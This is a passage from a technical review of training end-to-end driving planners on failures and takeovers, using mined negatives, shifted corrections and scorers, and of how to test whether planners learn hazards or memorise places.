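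3. Store those that score zero. This means a serious violation, such as a collision, leaving the road or running a red light.
4. Each time training uses the scene, discard stored trajectories less than 0.3 m from the human's and draw up to 16 of the others at random.

This gave at least one negative for 85.8% of the training samples. The negatives were a median of 0.80 m from the human trajectory, and about 9% were within 0.5 m.

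### How hard to push

Let $a$ be the distance between a negative and the human trajectory, and $d$ the distance between the negative and the planner's current output. The repulsion loss for that negative is

$$\ell = \max(0,\; 0.9\,a - d)$$

The penalty applies when the planner's distance $d$ from the negative is less than the margin, $0.9a$, where $a$ is the negative's distance from the human path. If the planner copies the human exactly, $d$ equals $a$ and the penalty is zero. By the triangle inequality, the penalty stays at zero while the planner is within $0.1a$ of the human path, which is 8 cm for a typical negative.

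A car passing a parked van illustrates why the margin matters. Let $y$ be the car's sideways position in metres, where 0 is the human driver's path and positive values are further from the van. A negative example at $y = -0.8$ clips the van. The imitation term in the loss is $y^2$, and the repulsion term is $w\max(0, M-|y+0.8|)$, where $M$ is the margin and $w$ is the weight. The table shows where their sum is lowest.

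| Repulsion | Best position, $w = 0.2$ | Best position, $w = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Margin of 0.72 m (0.9 × 0.8) | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed margin of 1 m | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| No limit | 0.10 | 0.50 |

Between the van and the human's line, attraction and repulsion both move the car away from the van. Past the human's line, attraction pulls the car back while repulsion keeps pushing it away from the van. With a fixed margin of 1 m, the unsafe trajectory is still close enough to repel the car at the human's line, and the car ends up as much as 20 cm past that line, towards oncoming traffic. With no limit on the repulsion, the shift keeps growing with the weight on repulsion.

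A smaller fixed margin has the opposite problem. The margin can be at most 0.3 m to avoid conflict with a negative only 0.3 m from the human path. The negative at −0.8 then has no effect on a car at −0.45, which is passing uncomfortably close to the van.

Growing margins do not remove every conflict. If the planner's output is at −1.0, beyond the negative, repulsion pushes it further into the van. With a weight of 2, the two forces balance there and the output is stuck. Zhang and colleagues argue for the growing margin for the same reason the van example illustrates, but their ablations do not compare it with a fixed margin.

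The negatives are also used in a contrastive loss that compares trajectories instead of scenes. During training, the network scores how well each trajectory fits the current camera image, and the loss trains it to score the human driver's trajectory above the negatives. The scoring part is removed before the planner drives, so it adds no computation on the road. In one illustration with trajectories from Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, each trajectory scored highest in its own scene, but telling three cities' scenes apart is much easier than telling a safe pass from a close one.

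### What the mined negatives improved

Zhang and colleagues trained on about 103,000 NAVSIM samples and tested on navhard, a collection of difficult scenes. Each test has a first stage with a recorded scene and a second stage with artificial follow-up scenes.

| Version of the planner | Score on navhard |
|---|---|
| Before retraining | 37.7 |
| Further training without negatives | 38.2 |
| Ranking loss only | 38.8 |
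| Repulsion loss only | 39.1 |
| Both losses | 40.4 |

Further training explains only 0.5 points of the gain, and using negatives still did better when training ran up to three times as long. The exact size of the gain is less certain because Zhang and colleagues compared settings on the test scenes, as NAVSIM's second version has no separate validation set. The six neighbouring settings they tried scored between 39.0 and 39.8, which puts the benefit of the negatives at roughly one to two points. The rule-based PDM-Closed scored 56.6 on the same test, although it does not have to interpret camera images.

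Most of the improvement came from staying on the road. In the recorded scenes of navhard, the share of plans that kept to the drivable area rose from 88.7% to 94.4%. The score for avoiding collisions fell from 96.8 to 96.6, and in the follow-up scenes from 79.5 to 79.2. On NAVSIM's ordinary test set, the overall score rose from 92.2 to 93.3. The planner again stayed on the road more often but scored slightly worse on avoiding collisions.

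The 1 m limit may explain this pattern. A sideways error of less than a metre can put a wheel over the kerb, but braking errors quickly exceed the limit. In the emergency stop at J, a plan that brakes steadily but slightly too gently to avoid the pedestrian has an ADE of about 1.4 m over four seconds, so the search would never select it. Even a constant speed error of 0.45 m/s would exclude a plan. The mined failures therefore probably include many road departures and few late stops, but Zhang and colleagues do not break them down by type.

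The planner also drove in HUGSIM, a photorealistic closed-loop simulator, without any training on it. The scores below combine route completion with safety and comfort.

| Version | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 64.0 | 16.1 | 16.1 | 12.6 | 27.2 |
| After retraining with negatives | 81.7 | 15.8 | 14.2 | 10.8 | 30.6 |

The overall closed-loop score rose only because of the easy scenarios. On hard scenarios the score fell by about an eighth, though the paper describes that result as nearly unchanged. This is disappointing for a method meant to improve driving in dangerous situations.

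Zhang and colleagues also show two collisions that the planner avoided before retraining. In one, the human driver overtook a stopped vehicle. The original planner slowed down behind the vehicle, but the retrained planner drove straight into it. In the other, the retrained planner turned into a lane too close to a vehicle already there. The distance limit may also have caused the crash with the stopped vehicle. A path that continues straight can be well over a metre from an overtaking path, in which case the training would have included no negative example like it.

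### Other sources of negatives

A fixed set offers the same trajectories in every scene, whether or not they suit it. BeyondDrive, the method in *Beyond Imitation* (2026), trains a separate generator to propose failures for each scene, then keeps those that are unsafe but close to the human path. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the whole method on their own planner, using BeyondDrive's original negatives. Their version scored 38.8 on navhard and 92.9 on the ordinary test set, against 40.4 and 93.3 for NegWAM. Because a competitor ran these tests, they are weak evidence that a fixed set works better than a generator.

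*ReWorld* (Xia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) followed BeyondDrive's procedure and generated 64 candidates per scene. It used only one negative, the candidate closest to the human trajectory among those with a NAVSIM score below 0.6. This threshold is looser than requiring a score of zero. In the version of the score it used, a car that stays still, safely and comfortably, gets $7/12$, or 0.58, so a safe stop can count as a failure. However, a safe stop will seldom be chosen as the negative when the human kept driving.

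Their repulsion has no margin. The loss is the negative of the distance to the bad trajectory, so moving further away always lowers it, as in the last row of the van table. Only the imitation loss limits how far the planner moves, and the result depends heavily on the balance between the two losses. The starting planner scored 89.5, and repulsion weights of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 gave 89.4, 89.6 and 90.4. Xia and colleagues report that larger weights made the driving worse because repulsion competed with imitation. They give one score per weight, and most of the gain comes between 0.03 and 0.04, so some of it may be chance.

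When Zhang and colleagues draw several negatives for a scene, they average the penalty over all of them, including those too far from the planned trajectory to affect it. If the trajectory is close to only one of 16 negatives, that negative has a sixteenth of the effect it would have alone.

Abouelazm, Polley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waypoint Regression*, average over the worst cases only. Their planner estimates a cost for each of 512 trajectories that the car could physically drive. Training requires each one to cost more than the human's by a margin $m_i$:

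$$v_i = \max(0,\; C_{\text{human}} - C_i + m_i)$$

Here $C_i$ is the estimated cost of trajectory $i$, and $v_i$ is the amount by which that cost falls short. The loss is the average of the 32 largest shortfalls. Earlier planners of this type often trained on only the largest shortfall, which corrects one trajectory at a time. Abouelazm and colleagues wanted the costs of neighbouring trajectories to vary smoothly, because their planner blends low-cost trajectories into its final plan.

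The margin grows with distance from the human path and rises sharply if the trajectory collides or leaves the road. Each part's contribution was tested on nuScenes and on 465 logs from Germany that the planner had not trained on.

| Basis of the margin | Collisions, nuScenes | Collisions, German logs |
|---|---|---|
| Distance only | 0.20% | 1.71% |
| Collisions and road departures only | 0.11% | 1.48% |
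| Both | 0.07% | 0.68% |

Each nuScenes collision rate comes from a handful of frames, but the difference is clearer in the German logs. Information about danger helped most when the planner was also trained to stay near the human path. However, all these collision rates are open-loop.

### Negatives for sparse failures

Negative examples are useful to a fleet with few failure records because each record can supply many of them without new driving. With up to 16 per record, the bus study's 756 failures could yield thousands. Sural and Rajkumar (2026) find in *DriveSafer* that many catastrophic failures of current generative planners involve breaking physical constraints or safety requirements, and an automatic scorer has a reasonable chance of catching these violations.

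But all the negatives from a record have the same junction and traffic, so they add more ways to fail at J and no information about K. They also do not rule out "brake at J". A needless stop at an empty junction reduces progress but breaks none of the rules that reduce the NAVSIM score to zero, so Zhang and colleagues' search would never select it as a negative. Arasteh and colleagues' check counts a stuck car as a failure, so it would catch a planner that stops at J and never sets off again.

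The scorer can also be wrong about danger. If the vehicle ahead is missing from the logged signals, as in some of the takeovers that Wang and Zhou reviewed, the scorer labels a trajectory that drives into it as safe, and validity training would then make that trajectory more likely. The scorer may also miss navigation errors, which were common in Ren and colleagues' fleet, because a car that misses its turn may not hit anything or break any rule.

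Zhang and colleagues search for failures around the human trajectory and keep training the planner to imitate it. This causes a problem with takeover records that mostly doesn't arise with NAVSIM's ordinary recordings. If the driver took over late and braked hard, the search centres on that late response, and the imitation loss trains the planner to copy it.

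## Correcting what the human driver did at a takeover

Behaviour cloning on a takeover record copies the planner's mistake as well as the driver's correction. Suppose the emergency stop at junction J was a takeover. The planner held 10 m/s until the car was 12 metres from the pedestrian. The driver then took control, braked at 5 m/s² and stopped two metres short of the pedestrian. Two seconds before the takeover, the pedestrian was 32 metres away, and the training target for that moment is two more seconds at 10 m/s followed by the emergency stop. Braking at 1.7 m/s² from that point would have stopped the car in the same place, but the record doesn't include that plan.

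### What late takeovers teach

Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, trained a simulated humanoid robot on three equally large sets of corrections that differed in how late the supervisor stepped in. The robot's average reward was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with medium ones and 3,343 with long ones. The supervisor was a program, so its corrections were competent and varied mainly in timing.

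In the same study's driving simulations, human supervisors sometimes intervened late even though they had not been told to delay. Sometimes they did not react in time, and sometimes they saw a mistake developing but waited to see whether the car would recover.

Spencer and colleagues treated driving just before an intervention as bad and driving without one as good enough. When a supervisor intervenes late, some of the "good enough" driving is already part of the mistake. Zhu and colleagues therefore asked supervisors to rate each intervention's lateness on a four-point scale, from a minor slip to a crash nobody could prevent. They used the ratings to train a cost function for the car's actions. A stretch of driving in which a supervisor intervened should have a higher cost than one that an equally or less tolerant supervisor let pass.

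On a simulated motorway, 85% of runs ended in a crash or off the road after ordinary imitation of the interventions, compared with 34% when training also used the learned cost function. At an intersection, the rate fell only from 45% to 40%. With cruder ratings of lateness, the motorway rate rose from 34% to 58%. Fleet logs usually contain no lateness ratings.

### Moving the correction earlier

Ren and colleagues try to work out a better target from the log itself. Their planner proposes 32 six-second trajectories and follows the one it ranks highest, repeating this ten times a second. For each training frame, they assemble 134 candidate targets:

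- the planner's 32 proposals, plus three altered copies of each, stretched or shrunk lengthwise and sideways by random factors
- the path the car actually took
- five copies of that path in which the human's correction starts 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 or 2.5 seconds earlier

If $p(u)$ is the car's recorded position $u$ seconds after the frame, the copy with the correction moved forward by $\Delta$ seconds is

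$$\tau_\Delta(u) = p(u+\Delta) - p(\Delta)$$

The first term skips the next $\Delta$ seconds of the recording, and the second moves the remaining path back to the car's current position. In the example at J, a shift of one second makes the car stop 12 metres from the pedestrian instead of 2.

Shifting the path makes the car brake earlier but just as hard, and a large shift can require harder braking than the car is capable of. With a shift of 2.5 seconds, the path starts where the human had already slowed to 7.5 m/s, and it stops after 5.6 metres. A car travelling at 10 m/s would have to brake at 8.9 m/s² to stop in that distance, close to the limit of its tyres. The method discards a shifted path only if its starting speed differs from the car's by more than 5 m/s, or its heading by more than 30 degrees, so it would keep this one, which differs by 2.5 m/s. Shifting can also make the car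 turn too soon. In two of the paper's four illustrations, a right turn at night and a curved ramp, some shifted paths left the road.

### Scoring candidates from takeovers

A second network, the scorer, therefore has to choose among the candidates. Preference learning trains a network from judgements about which behaviour is better, usually in pairs. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *TakeAD*, applied it to takeovers in the CARLA simulator. A rule-based expert took control for two seconds when it predicted a collision or its steering differed too much from the planner's. The planner first learned to imitate the expert, then trained on pairs with a loss that, without its adjustment for output length, is

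$$-\log \sigma\bigl(\beta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid s) - \beta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid s) - \gamma\bigr)$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred action, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$ sets the scale, and $\gamma$ sets the margin by which the preferred action should score above the rejected one.

Ren and colleagues argue that pairs are unreliable for six-second trajectories, because the car never completes the plan that the human interrupts. Before a takeover, the recorded path also contains the planner's mistake, so it is a doubtful choice for the preferred half of a pair. Their unpaired loss assumes only that the recorded path in the six seconds before a takeover was undesirable:

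$$\mathcal{L}_{UP} = \log\bigl(1 + e^{\,q_{\text{rec}} - \tilde q}\bigr), \qquad \tilde q = \log\Bigl(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{q_i}\Bigr)$$

where $q_{\text{rec}}$ is the score of the recorded path and $\tilde q$ is a kind of average over the $n$ other candidates. The loss falls as the recorded path's score drops below that average. A second loss rewards a high score for the candidate closest to the recorded path. It has full weight in normal driving and after takeovers, and a tenth of that weight in the six seconds before.

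Neither loss identifies the best alternative before a takeover, so the scorer has to infer it from what it has learned about good driving elsewhere. The unpaired loss also treats every takeover as a sign of failure. DRARL filters out casual takeovers, but Ren and colleagues describe no such filter, so a needless takeover lowers the score of sound driving.

The method replaces a training target only in the six seconds before a takeover, and only if the best candidate's score exceeds the recorded path's by more than 0.1. This threshold is low because the scores act as logarithms, so a difference of 0.1 corresponds to a ratio of about 1.1. Ren and colleagues then retrain only the parts of the planner that propose and rank trajectories.

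On 15,202 frames of ordinary human driving, the scorer's choices were on average 1.56 metres from the human's path over six seconds, against 1.75 metres without the unpaired loss and 5.00 metres for random choices. This shows that the scorer recognises ordinary driving, but its corrections before takeovers can't be checked this way, because the frames before a takeover have no good human path for comparison.

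### Results on 587 reconstructed takeovers

For the closed-loop test, Ren and colleagues took takeovers that had been held out from training and rebuilt them in a simulator that renders camera and lidar data. The published percentages correspond to the following numbers of cases passed.

| Type of case | Cases | Before retraining | Plain imitation of takeovers | Corrected targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
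| Another vehicle cuts in | 245 | 213 | 208 | 227 |
| Meeting oncoming traffic | 57 | 35 | 45 | 47 |
| Passing an obstacle with oncoming traffic | 49 | 20 | 19 | 25 |
| Junction | 189 | 128 | 140 | 146 |
| Unprotected left turn | 47 | 20 | 30 | 34 |
| All | 587 | 416 (70.87%) | 442 (75.30%) | 479 (81.60%) |

Plain imitation helped overall, despite the flaws in its targets. It passed five fewer cut-ins and one fewer obstacle case than the original planner, but those losses are too small to prove harm. The paper gives only totals, so plain imitation may have repaired some cut-ins and broken others. Even if it broke five and repaired none, chance alone would make five changes all go the same way one time in sixteen.

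The planner trained on corrected targets passed 37 more cases than the one trained by plain imitation, and 19 of those were cut-ins. This fits the idea that late responses do the most damage when another vehicle suddenly reduces the gap, although the study did not test this. The choice of test cases alone is unlikely to explain the difference, but luck in training could explain part of it, because the paper reports only one result per method.

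Ren and colleagues got worse results when they used the same data in other ways. Choosing targets only from the planner's 32 unaltered proposals gave 431 passes, fewer than plain imitation. Correcting the targets with a conventional trajectory optimiser gave 422, although that version passed 48 of the 57 meetings with oncoming traffic, one more than the planner trained on the scorer's targets. Training the planner directly to raise its score gave 454. The researchers suggest that direct training moved the planner towards trajectories unlike those the scorer had learned to judge.

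In all these tests, the surrounding traffic repeated its recorded movements without reacting to the planner. A planner that brakes early may therefore be hit from behind, as in Lu and colleagues' simulator, and this would count against the corrected version. But an oncoming driver who gave way in the recording will always give way again, which makes some cases too easy. It is unclear whether the replay raised or lowered the scores.

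The listed checks cover valid output and collisions with road users, obstacles and kerbs, but not progress or route-following, so a planner could pass some cases by stopping unnecessarily. In the paper's pedestrian example, the retrained planner moved on after braking, but the test does not score this. The test also has no category for navigation problems, the largest group in the raw takeover logs.

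### Which parts of the method mattered

Ren and colleagues also tested versions with parts removed or changed. The totals differ because some runs failed for hardware reasons.

| Version | Cases passed |
|---|---|
| Full method | 484 of 594 |
| No altered copies of the planner's proposals | 435 of 594 |
| Five altered copies of each proposal instead of three | 467 of 594 |
| Correction moved by 0.5 seconds only | 447 of 594 |
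| Correction moved by up to 1.5 seconds | 451 of 594 |
| Full method | 481 of 591 |
| Scorer without the unpaired loss | 456 of 591 |
| Scorer with paired preferences | 451 of 591 |
| No time window or score margin for replacements | 469 of 591 |

Moving the human's correction earlier was not enough by itself. Without the altered proposals, the planner passed 73.2% of cases, slightly less than plain imitation on nearly the same set. With five altered copies instead of three, the planner passed 17 fewer cases. The method always takes the highest-scoring trajectory, so a larger pool may make it more likely that a bad one is scored too high and chosen. Variation between training runs could also explain a difference of that size.

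Adding time shifts of 1 and 1.5 seconds gained only four cases, while adding 2 and 2.5 seconds gained 33. This may be because many of these drivers reacted about two seconds late, but such a sudden jump also suggests some noise. The paper mentions no separate set of cases for choosing such settings, so the result for the best combination may slightly overstate the improvement.

In a sample of training batches, the full method replaced 34% of the targets in the six seconds before takeovers. The rest kept the recorded path, including any mistakes in it. Removing the time window and margin raised the share of replaced targets to 78%, but the planner then passed 12 fewer cases.

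A planner trained on better targets can still memorise the place, because "brake at this junction" fits the corrected, earlier stop as well as the original late one. The paper doesn't report whether the held-out takeovers happened at different junctions from the training ones.

### Supervising the seconds before a takeover

TakeVLA, the method in *Learning from Mistakes*, trains the planner SimLingo on expert takeovers. SimLingo outputs a short statement of what the car should do, then a path and speed. In the CARLA simulator, a rule-based expert with perfect information takes over for 2.5 seconds when the planner fails to slow for a car ahead, is about to collide or gets stuck. The planner learns to imitate the expert's driving during those seconds. For the second before the takeover, TakeVLA has no reliable trajectory to train on, so it corrects only the statement, using a warning such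 as "Stop now to avoid a collision".

A further stage rebuilds two-second scenes from the takeover data, with other road users repeating their recorded movements. The planner tries several responses in each scene, and training favours those that avoid collisions and stay near the expert's path.

After three rounds of data collection and training, the driving score on Bench2Drive rose from 84.79 to 89.72, and the share of routes passed rose from 64.84% to 73.73%. The average time to collision rose by 0.85 seconds, or 11.76%. In the first round, adding the early warnings raised the average time to collision from 7.53 to 7.99 seconds, but raised the share of routes passed by only 0.3 points, which is less than one of the 220 routes. The warnings therefore seem to have produced larger gaps without preventing many more failures.

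The planner drove best when takeover data made up 20% of the training samples, and worst when it made up all of them.

*RoG-DAgger* (Zhong, Sicking and colleagues, 2026) argues that one warning covers many moments that call for different paths and speeds. But an expert's trajectory can also be a bad target. The researchers let a planner drive in CARLA until it crashed, then used a rule-based expert to plan a trajectory from each moment in the two seconds before the crash. In a short simulation, the expert's plan still led to a collision in 29.6% of 9,565 frames.

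For the final second alone, the figure was 43.2% of 5,568 frames. If those frames are the later half of the longer window, the rate in the earlier half was about 11%, so one more second made most of the collisions avoidable. The expert mostly braked along its planned route, even when only a change of path could have prevented the crash.

Zhong and colleagues changed the expert supervision in three ways:

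- When braking is not enough, the expert also tries paths shifted sideways by up to three metres and, inside junctions, speeds above zero. It uses the first combination that avoids a collision in the short simulation.
- In some runs, the expert waits until braking alone would fail but a safe change of path still exists, and then takes over.
- If the planner's camera could not see the road user involved in a crash, the frames before the crash are left out of training.

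The retrained planner passed 73.51% of Bench2Drive's routes, with a driving score of 90.34, close to TakeVLA's results. The paper compares this with SimLingo's published scores, which gives gains of 6.2 points in routes passed and 5.3 in driving score. But the team started from a modified SimLingo that passed 66.36% of routes and scored 86.59, so retraining added about 7.2 and 3.8 points.

When trained without the frames from before takeovers, the planner passed only 68.04% of routes, so those frames probably account for much of the improvement. A more conventional version of DAgger, with the original expert and simpler takeover rules, reached 66.66%, barely above the starting point. The original expert drove better than the modified one, passing 92.27% of routes against 81.81%. An expert that drives better therefore does not necessarily train a better planner, although this comparison changed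 the timing of the takeovers as well as the expert.

The success rate also rose on Fail2Drive's new types of scenario, from 55% to 66%, but barely changed on familiar ones. The planner did worse on a group of scenarios that test whether harmless changes disrupt its driving, which Zhong and colleagues attribute to excessive caution near roadworks. All of this took place in CARLA. The "last safe moment" is an estimate, because other road users do not react in the short simulations and the expert tries only some of the possible paths.

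### The nearest safe correction

*RefineDrive* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2026) starts from failures that its planner produces in recorded NAVSIM scenes. NegWAM only pushes the planner away from a failed plan, whereas RefineDrive gives it a specific replacement, kept as close as possible to the original because a failed plan may be mostly right. For example, if the planner clips a kerb while following a slow car that the human overtook, copying the human would change far more than the error.

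The search uses a bank of human trajectories from the training scenes, grouped by shape. Starting with the group most like the failed trajectory $\tau^-$, it selects

$$\tau^* = \arg\min_{\tau \in \mathcal{B}_k,\; F(\tau)=1} \lVert \phi(\tau) - \phi(\tau^-) \rVert$$

where $\mathcal{B}_k$ is the group and $\phi$ lists a trajectory's positions and headings on a common scale. $F(\tau)$ is 1 if the trajectory avoids at-fault collisions, stays on the road and keeps a safe time to collision in the current scene. If a group has no safe trajectory, the search moves to the next. The planner then practises turning the failed trajectory into a description of the failure followed by the correction. When it drives, it plans directly, without this repair step.

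The planner scored 87.7 on NAVSIM before this training, 88.2 after training with the human's path as the correction, and 88.6 with the nearest safe path. Over 32,650 failures, the nearest safe paths themselves averaged 95.4 on the same scale, slightly below the human paths' 95.8, so a smaller correction may be easier to learn from. However, the planner's 0.4-point advantage over training on human paths is weak evidence without repeated runs.

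Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 91.7 for the planner trained on nearest corrections and to 91.6 for the one trained on human paths. The first planner scored higher for avoiding at-fault collisions (98.7 against 98.1) but lower for progress (87.2 against 89.0). None of these tests was closed-loop.

The nearest safe trajectory can also leave little room for error. At J, the safe plan closest to driving through barely passes the time-to-collision check. Ren and colleagues instead move the correction earlier to gain distance. RefineDrive doesn't depend on a good human response, which would help with late takeovers. But it looks for corrections only after a collision or a road departure, so it would leave a missed turn uncorrected.

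## Testing whether a planner has learned or memorised

Corrected targets, negative examples and altered scenes can all raise a planner's average score, but so can a habit of braking at junction J. Finding out whether the planner has learned to recognise the hazard or memorised the place requires testing its response to each separately.

### What to test

Suppose engineers retrain a planner on the ten stops at J. They could then run the old and new planners on five sets of cases:

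- the ten training stops
- other occasions when a pedestrian stepped out at J
- pedestrians stepping out at junctions that supplied no training cases, such as K
- J with a clear road
- ordinary driving everywhere else

| Change after retraining | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Stops for pedestrians at J and K, still drives through J when it is clear | The planner has learned the hazard |
| Stops at J even when it is clear, no better at K | It has memorised the place |
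| Passes the ten training stops, but fails when a pedestrian at J steps out a second later | It has memorised the recorded trajectory |
| Stops for pedestrians at J and K, but also at clear junctions | It has become too cautious |
| Better with pedestrians everywhere, worse at following or changing lanes | It has forgotten some ordinary driving |
| No better even on the training stops | Training was too short, the input lacks the pedestrian, or the recorded stops are poor examples |

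Results will usually show a mixture of learning and memorising. If success with pedestrians rose from 40% to 90% at the training junctions and from 40% to 60% at new ones, 20 points of the 50-point gain would have carried over to new places. Comparing gains is safer than comparing final scores, because the new junctions may be harder.

The engineers also need a control planner trained for just as long without the new failures. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned their planner on recovery data with altered navigation routes. The share of turns passed in the Odyssey simulator rose by 8 percentage points for one version and 9 for another. Continuing the earlier training for as long, with no new data, produced most of that gain.

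### How a random split leaks

A random split assigns each recording to the training or test set regardless of where it was made. Suppose a share $q$ of recordings goes to the test set and a junction has $m$ recordings. The chance that a test recording has none from the same junction in the training set is then $q^{m-1}$. With a fifth of the data in the test set, that chance is 20% for a junction with two recordings and 0.16% for one with five. In the invented dataset of 756 cases from 20 junctions, practically every test case would come from a junction in the training set, so the rule "brake at J" would do well on the test.

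Keeping whole drives together does not solve this, because vehicles return to the same places. NAVSIM keeps its test drives out of training and still has the overlap described earlier. Poh and colleagues found that 83.8% of NAVSIM's validation set also overlaps with the training set, so choosing a planner by its validation score can favour one that has memorised places.

A split by site puts every recording from a junction in the same set. Engineers can group recordings by their coordinates, then leave a gap between training and test areas. In Poh and colleagues' data, an earlier training drive helped most within two metres and had no detectable benefit beyond five. Takeover cases need a wider gap, because an eight-second plan at 10 m/s covers 80 metres of road.

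With only 20 junctions, a single test set of four could be unusually easy or hard. The engineers could instead train five planners, each on 16 junctions, and test each on the other four, so that every junction is in the test set once. They would need separate junctions for choosing settings such as the number of training passes.

Splitting the data by area changes the mix of driving in each set, which can hide the effect of memorisation. When Poh and colleagues tested each version of a planner on its own split's test set, the camera-based planner LTF scored only 0.3 points lower with the geographic split. On scenes that neither version had trained on, the gap was 3.8 points. Ego-MLP, which uses no sensors, scored 2.3 points higher with the geographic split when each version was tested on its own test set, but it did worse on those unseen scenes.

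### Experiments with new places

Few experiments from 2025 and 2026 keep whole sites or cities out of a planner's training. The clearest results are from NAVSIM, where planners with sensors lost 3.4 to 6.1 points. Poh and colleagues also compared two versions of DiffusionDrive on scenes that the standard version had trained on and the geographic version had not. The standard version led by about seven points, roughly the same as its lead on unseen scenes at places it knew. Remembering the place therefore helped almost as much as having trained on the exact scene.

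Memorisation also changes the score gaps between planners. DiffusionDrive's lead over LTF shrank from 6.4 to 4.2 points when neither had trained at the test locations, while DrivoR's lead over DiffusionDrive grew from 5.7 to 8.3. The ranking stayed the same, but a new method's two-point lead on the standard split may come from memorisation.

On nuScenes, a geographic split raised the planner SparseDrive's average collision rate from 0.08% to 0.79% and its average error from 0.61 to 0.76 metres. Its road-mapping accuracy fell by 59%. The size of the drop in planning performance is less certain than on NAVSIM, because the two splits were not compared on a common set of unseen scenes.

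Holding out a whole city ensures that training and test streets don't overlap, but it also removes that city's driving habits from training, such as the Pittsburgh left-turn custom that Zhu and colleagues describe. When Poh and colleagues removed Pittsburgh from training, even Ego-MLP, which has no sensor input, lost 3.3 points there. Unfamiliar driving habits, rather than unfamiliar places, therefore probably explain some of the 11 points that DiffusionDrive and LTF lost in Pittsburgh.

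Testing in a different simulator can expose narrow learning too. Gao and colleagues retrained their lane-keeping planner partly in AlpaSim, a simulator built from real recordings. Its pass rate on turns also rose from 11% to 56% in Odyssey and from 3% to 47% in HUGSIM, where it had not trained. Five of the planners they tested had a "home" simulator that their developers trained on or reported results for. On average, those five passed 64% of turns at home and 36% in the other two simulators. KE:SAI avoids one source of home advantage by using the same network weights on all six of its benchmarks.

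These experiments all cover ordinary driving or turns. Neither the bus study nor Ren and colleagues' fleet study reports results at junctions left out of retraining, so the test that would settle whether planners overfit to takeovers is still missing.

### How many cases are enough

Suppose an old planner passes 75% of hazards at new junctions and a retrained one passes 80%. If each planner drives its own set of independent cases, the number needed per planner is about

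$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two success rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of announcing a difference when there is none to 5%. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real, which statisticians call 80% power. For 75% and 80%, this gives

$$n = \frac{7.84 \times (0.1875+0.16)}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}090$$

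Detecting a larger improvement takes fewer cases, about 247 per planner for a rise to 85% and 97 for a rise to 90%. Ren and colleagues' test used 587 cases per planner, which would give only about a 54% chance of detecting the five-point rise.

If ten cases come from each junction and cases from the same junction have a correlation of 0.1, the number of cases required rises from 1,090 to about 2,070, according to the effective sample size formula. At a correlation of 0.5, it rises to about 6,000.

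Running both planners on the same cases reduces the number, because a hard case is hard for both. Cases that both pass or both fail say nothing about which planner is better. If $d$ is the share of cases where exactly one planner passes, and $\delta$ is the difference in success rates, the number of shared cases is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(d-\delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

If retraining repairs 10% of cases and breaks 5%, then $d = 0.15$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $n$ is about 460. If the two planners' results were unrelated, $d$ would be 0.35 and the formula would give 1,090 again. Testing both planners on the same cases reduces the number needed by less when an update changes many results. Li and colleagues' updates to PlanTF typically changed 26–29% of results, and at that rate a five-point gain would take 800 to 900 shared cases to detect.

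To combine pairing with an allowance for clustering, Poh and colleagues drew whole drives at random, with replacement, and recalculated the gap between two planners on those drives. They repeated this 2,000 times and used the middle 95% of results as the margin of error. For DiffusionDrive, the gap was 6.0 points, with an interval from 4.7 to 7.6. An operator with takeover data could draw whole junctions in the same way.

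That interval does not account for random variation between training runs, so Poh and colleagues trained DiffusionDrive and LTF three times on each split and compared every pair of runs. LTF's gap ranged from 2.8 to 4.9 points across pairs.

Perfect results need a different calculation. If a planner's true failure rate is $p$, the chance that it passes $n$ independent trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

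$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A hundred trials without a failure therefore show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3%. Showing that it is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and repeating the same stop at J 3,000 times would not count.

### What simulators can hide

NAVSIM tests a planner by having a simple vehicle model follow a single four-second plan among replayed traffic, according to *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026). The planner therefore never has to continue driving after its own mistakes.

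Replayed traffic also makes the hazard appear at the same time in every run, so a planner that has memorised when to brake will pass. Varying the timing would expose the memorisation.

Reactive traffic can hide a planner's mistakes by avoiding the collisions they would cause. If a planner pulls out too late and the car behind brakes hard, the test records no crash. A pedestrian programmed to wait for cars would remove the hazard at J. Engineers can catch some of these mistakes by recording how hard other road users had to brake.

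Rendered scenes let a planner see the results of its own driving, but they may make a place harder to recognise, so a planner that relies on memory could appear not to rely on it. This may be why Löwens and colleagues saw no loss in Pittsburgh. Poh and colleagues leave open whether memorisation affects scores on rendered scenes. Rendering is also slow. Poh and colleagues cite one to two hours of reconstruction per scene for NAVSIM's second version, so 460 new scenes would take 460 to 920 hours of processing.

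A single score can hide failures in any simulator. In HUGSIM, 81% of scenarios include inserted vehicles, and failed turns account for only 8–12% of the lost score. Gao and colleagues tested two planners that both scored 0.46, but one passed 51% of turns and the other 68%. To check that the turns were possible, they also replayed the human drives, which passed 88–100% of them. The same check would help with rendered hazards, where a failure may come from the simulator.

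### Waymo and the school buses in Austin

Waymo robotaxis repeatedly drove past stopped school buses in Austin, Texas, including after a software update meant to prevent it. Texas law requires drivers to stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus showing its stop signals.

Waymo gave its explanation in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. Its software already had a feature to keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After an August 2025 release changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour, a car stopping for a school bus sometimes wrongly registered itself as blocking the bus and drove on. Nothing in this account suggests that imitation learning or overfitting caused the fault, but the case shows how hard it is to check a fix.

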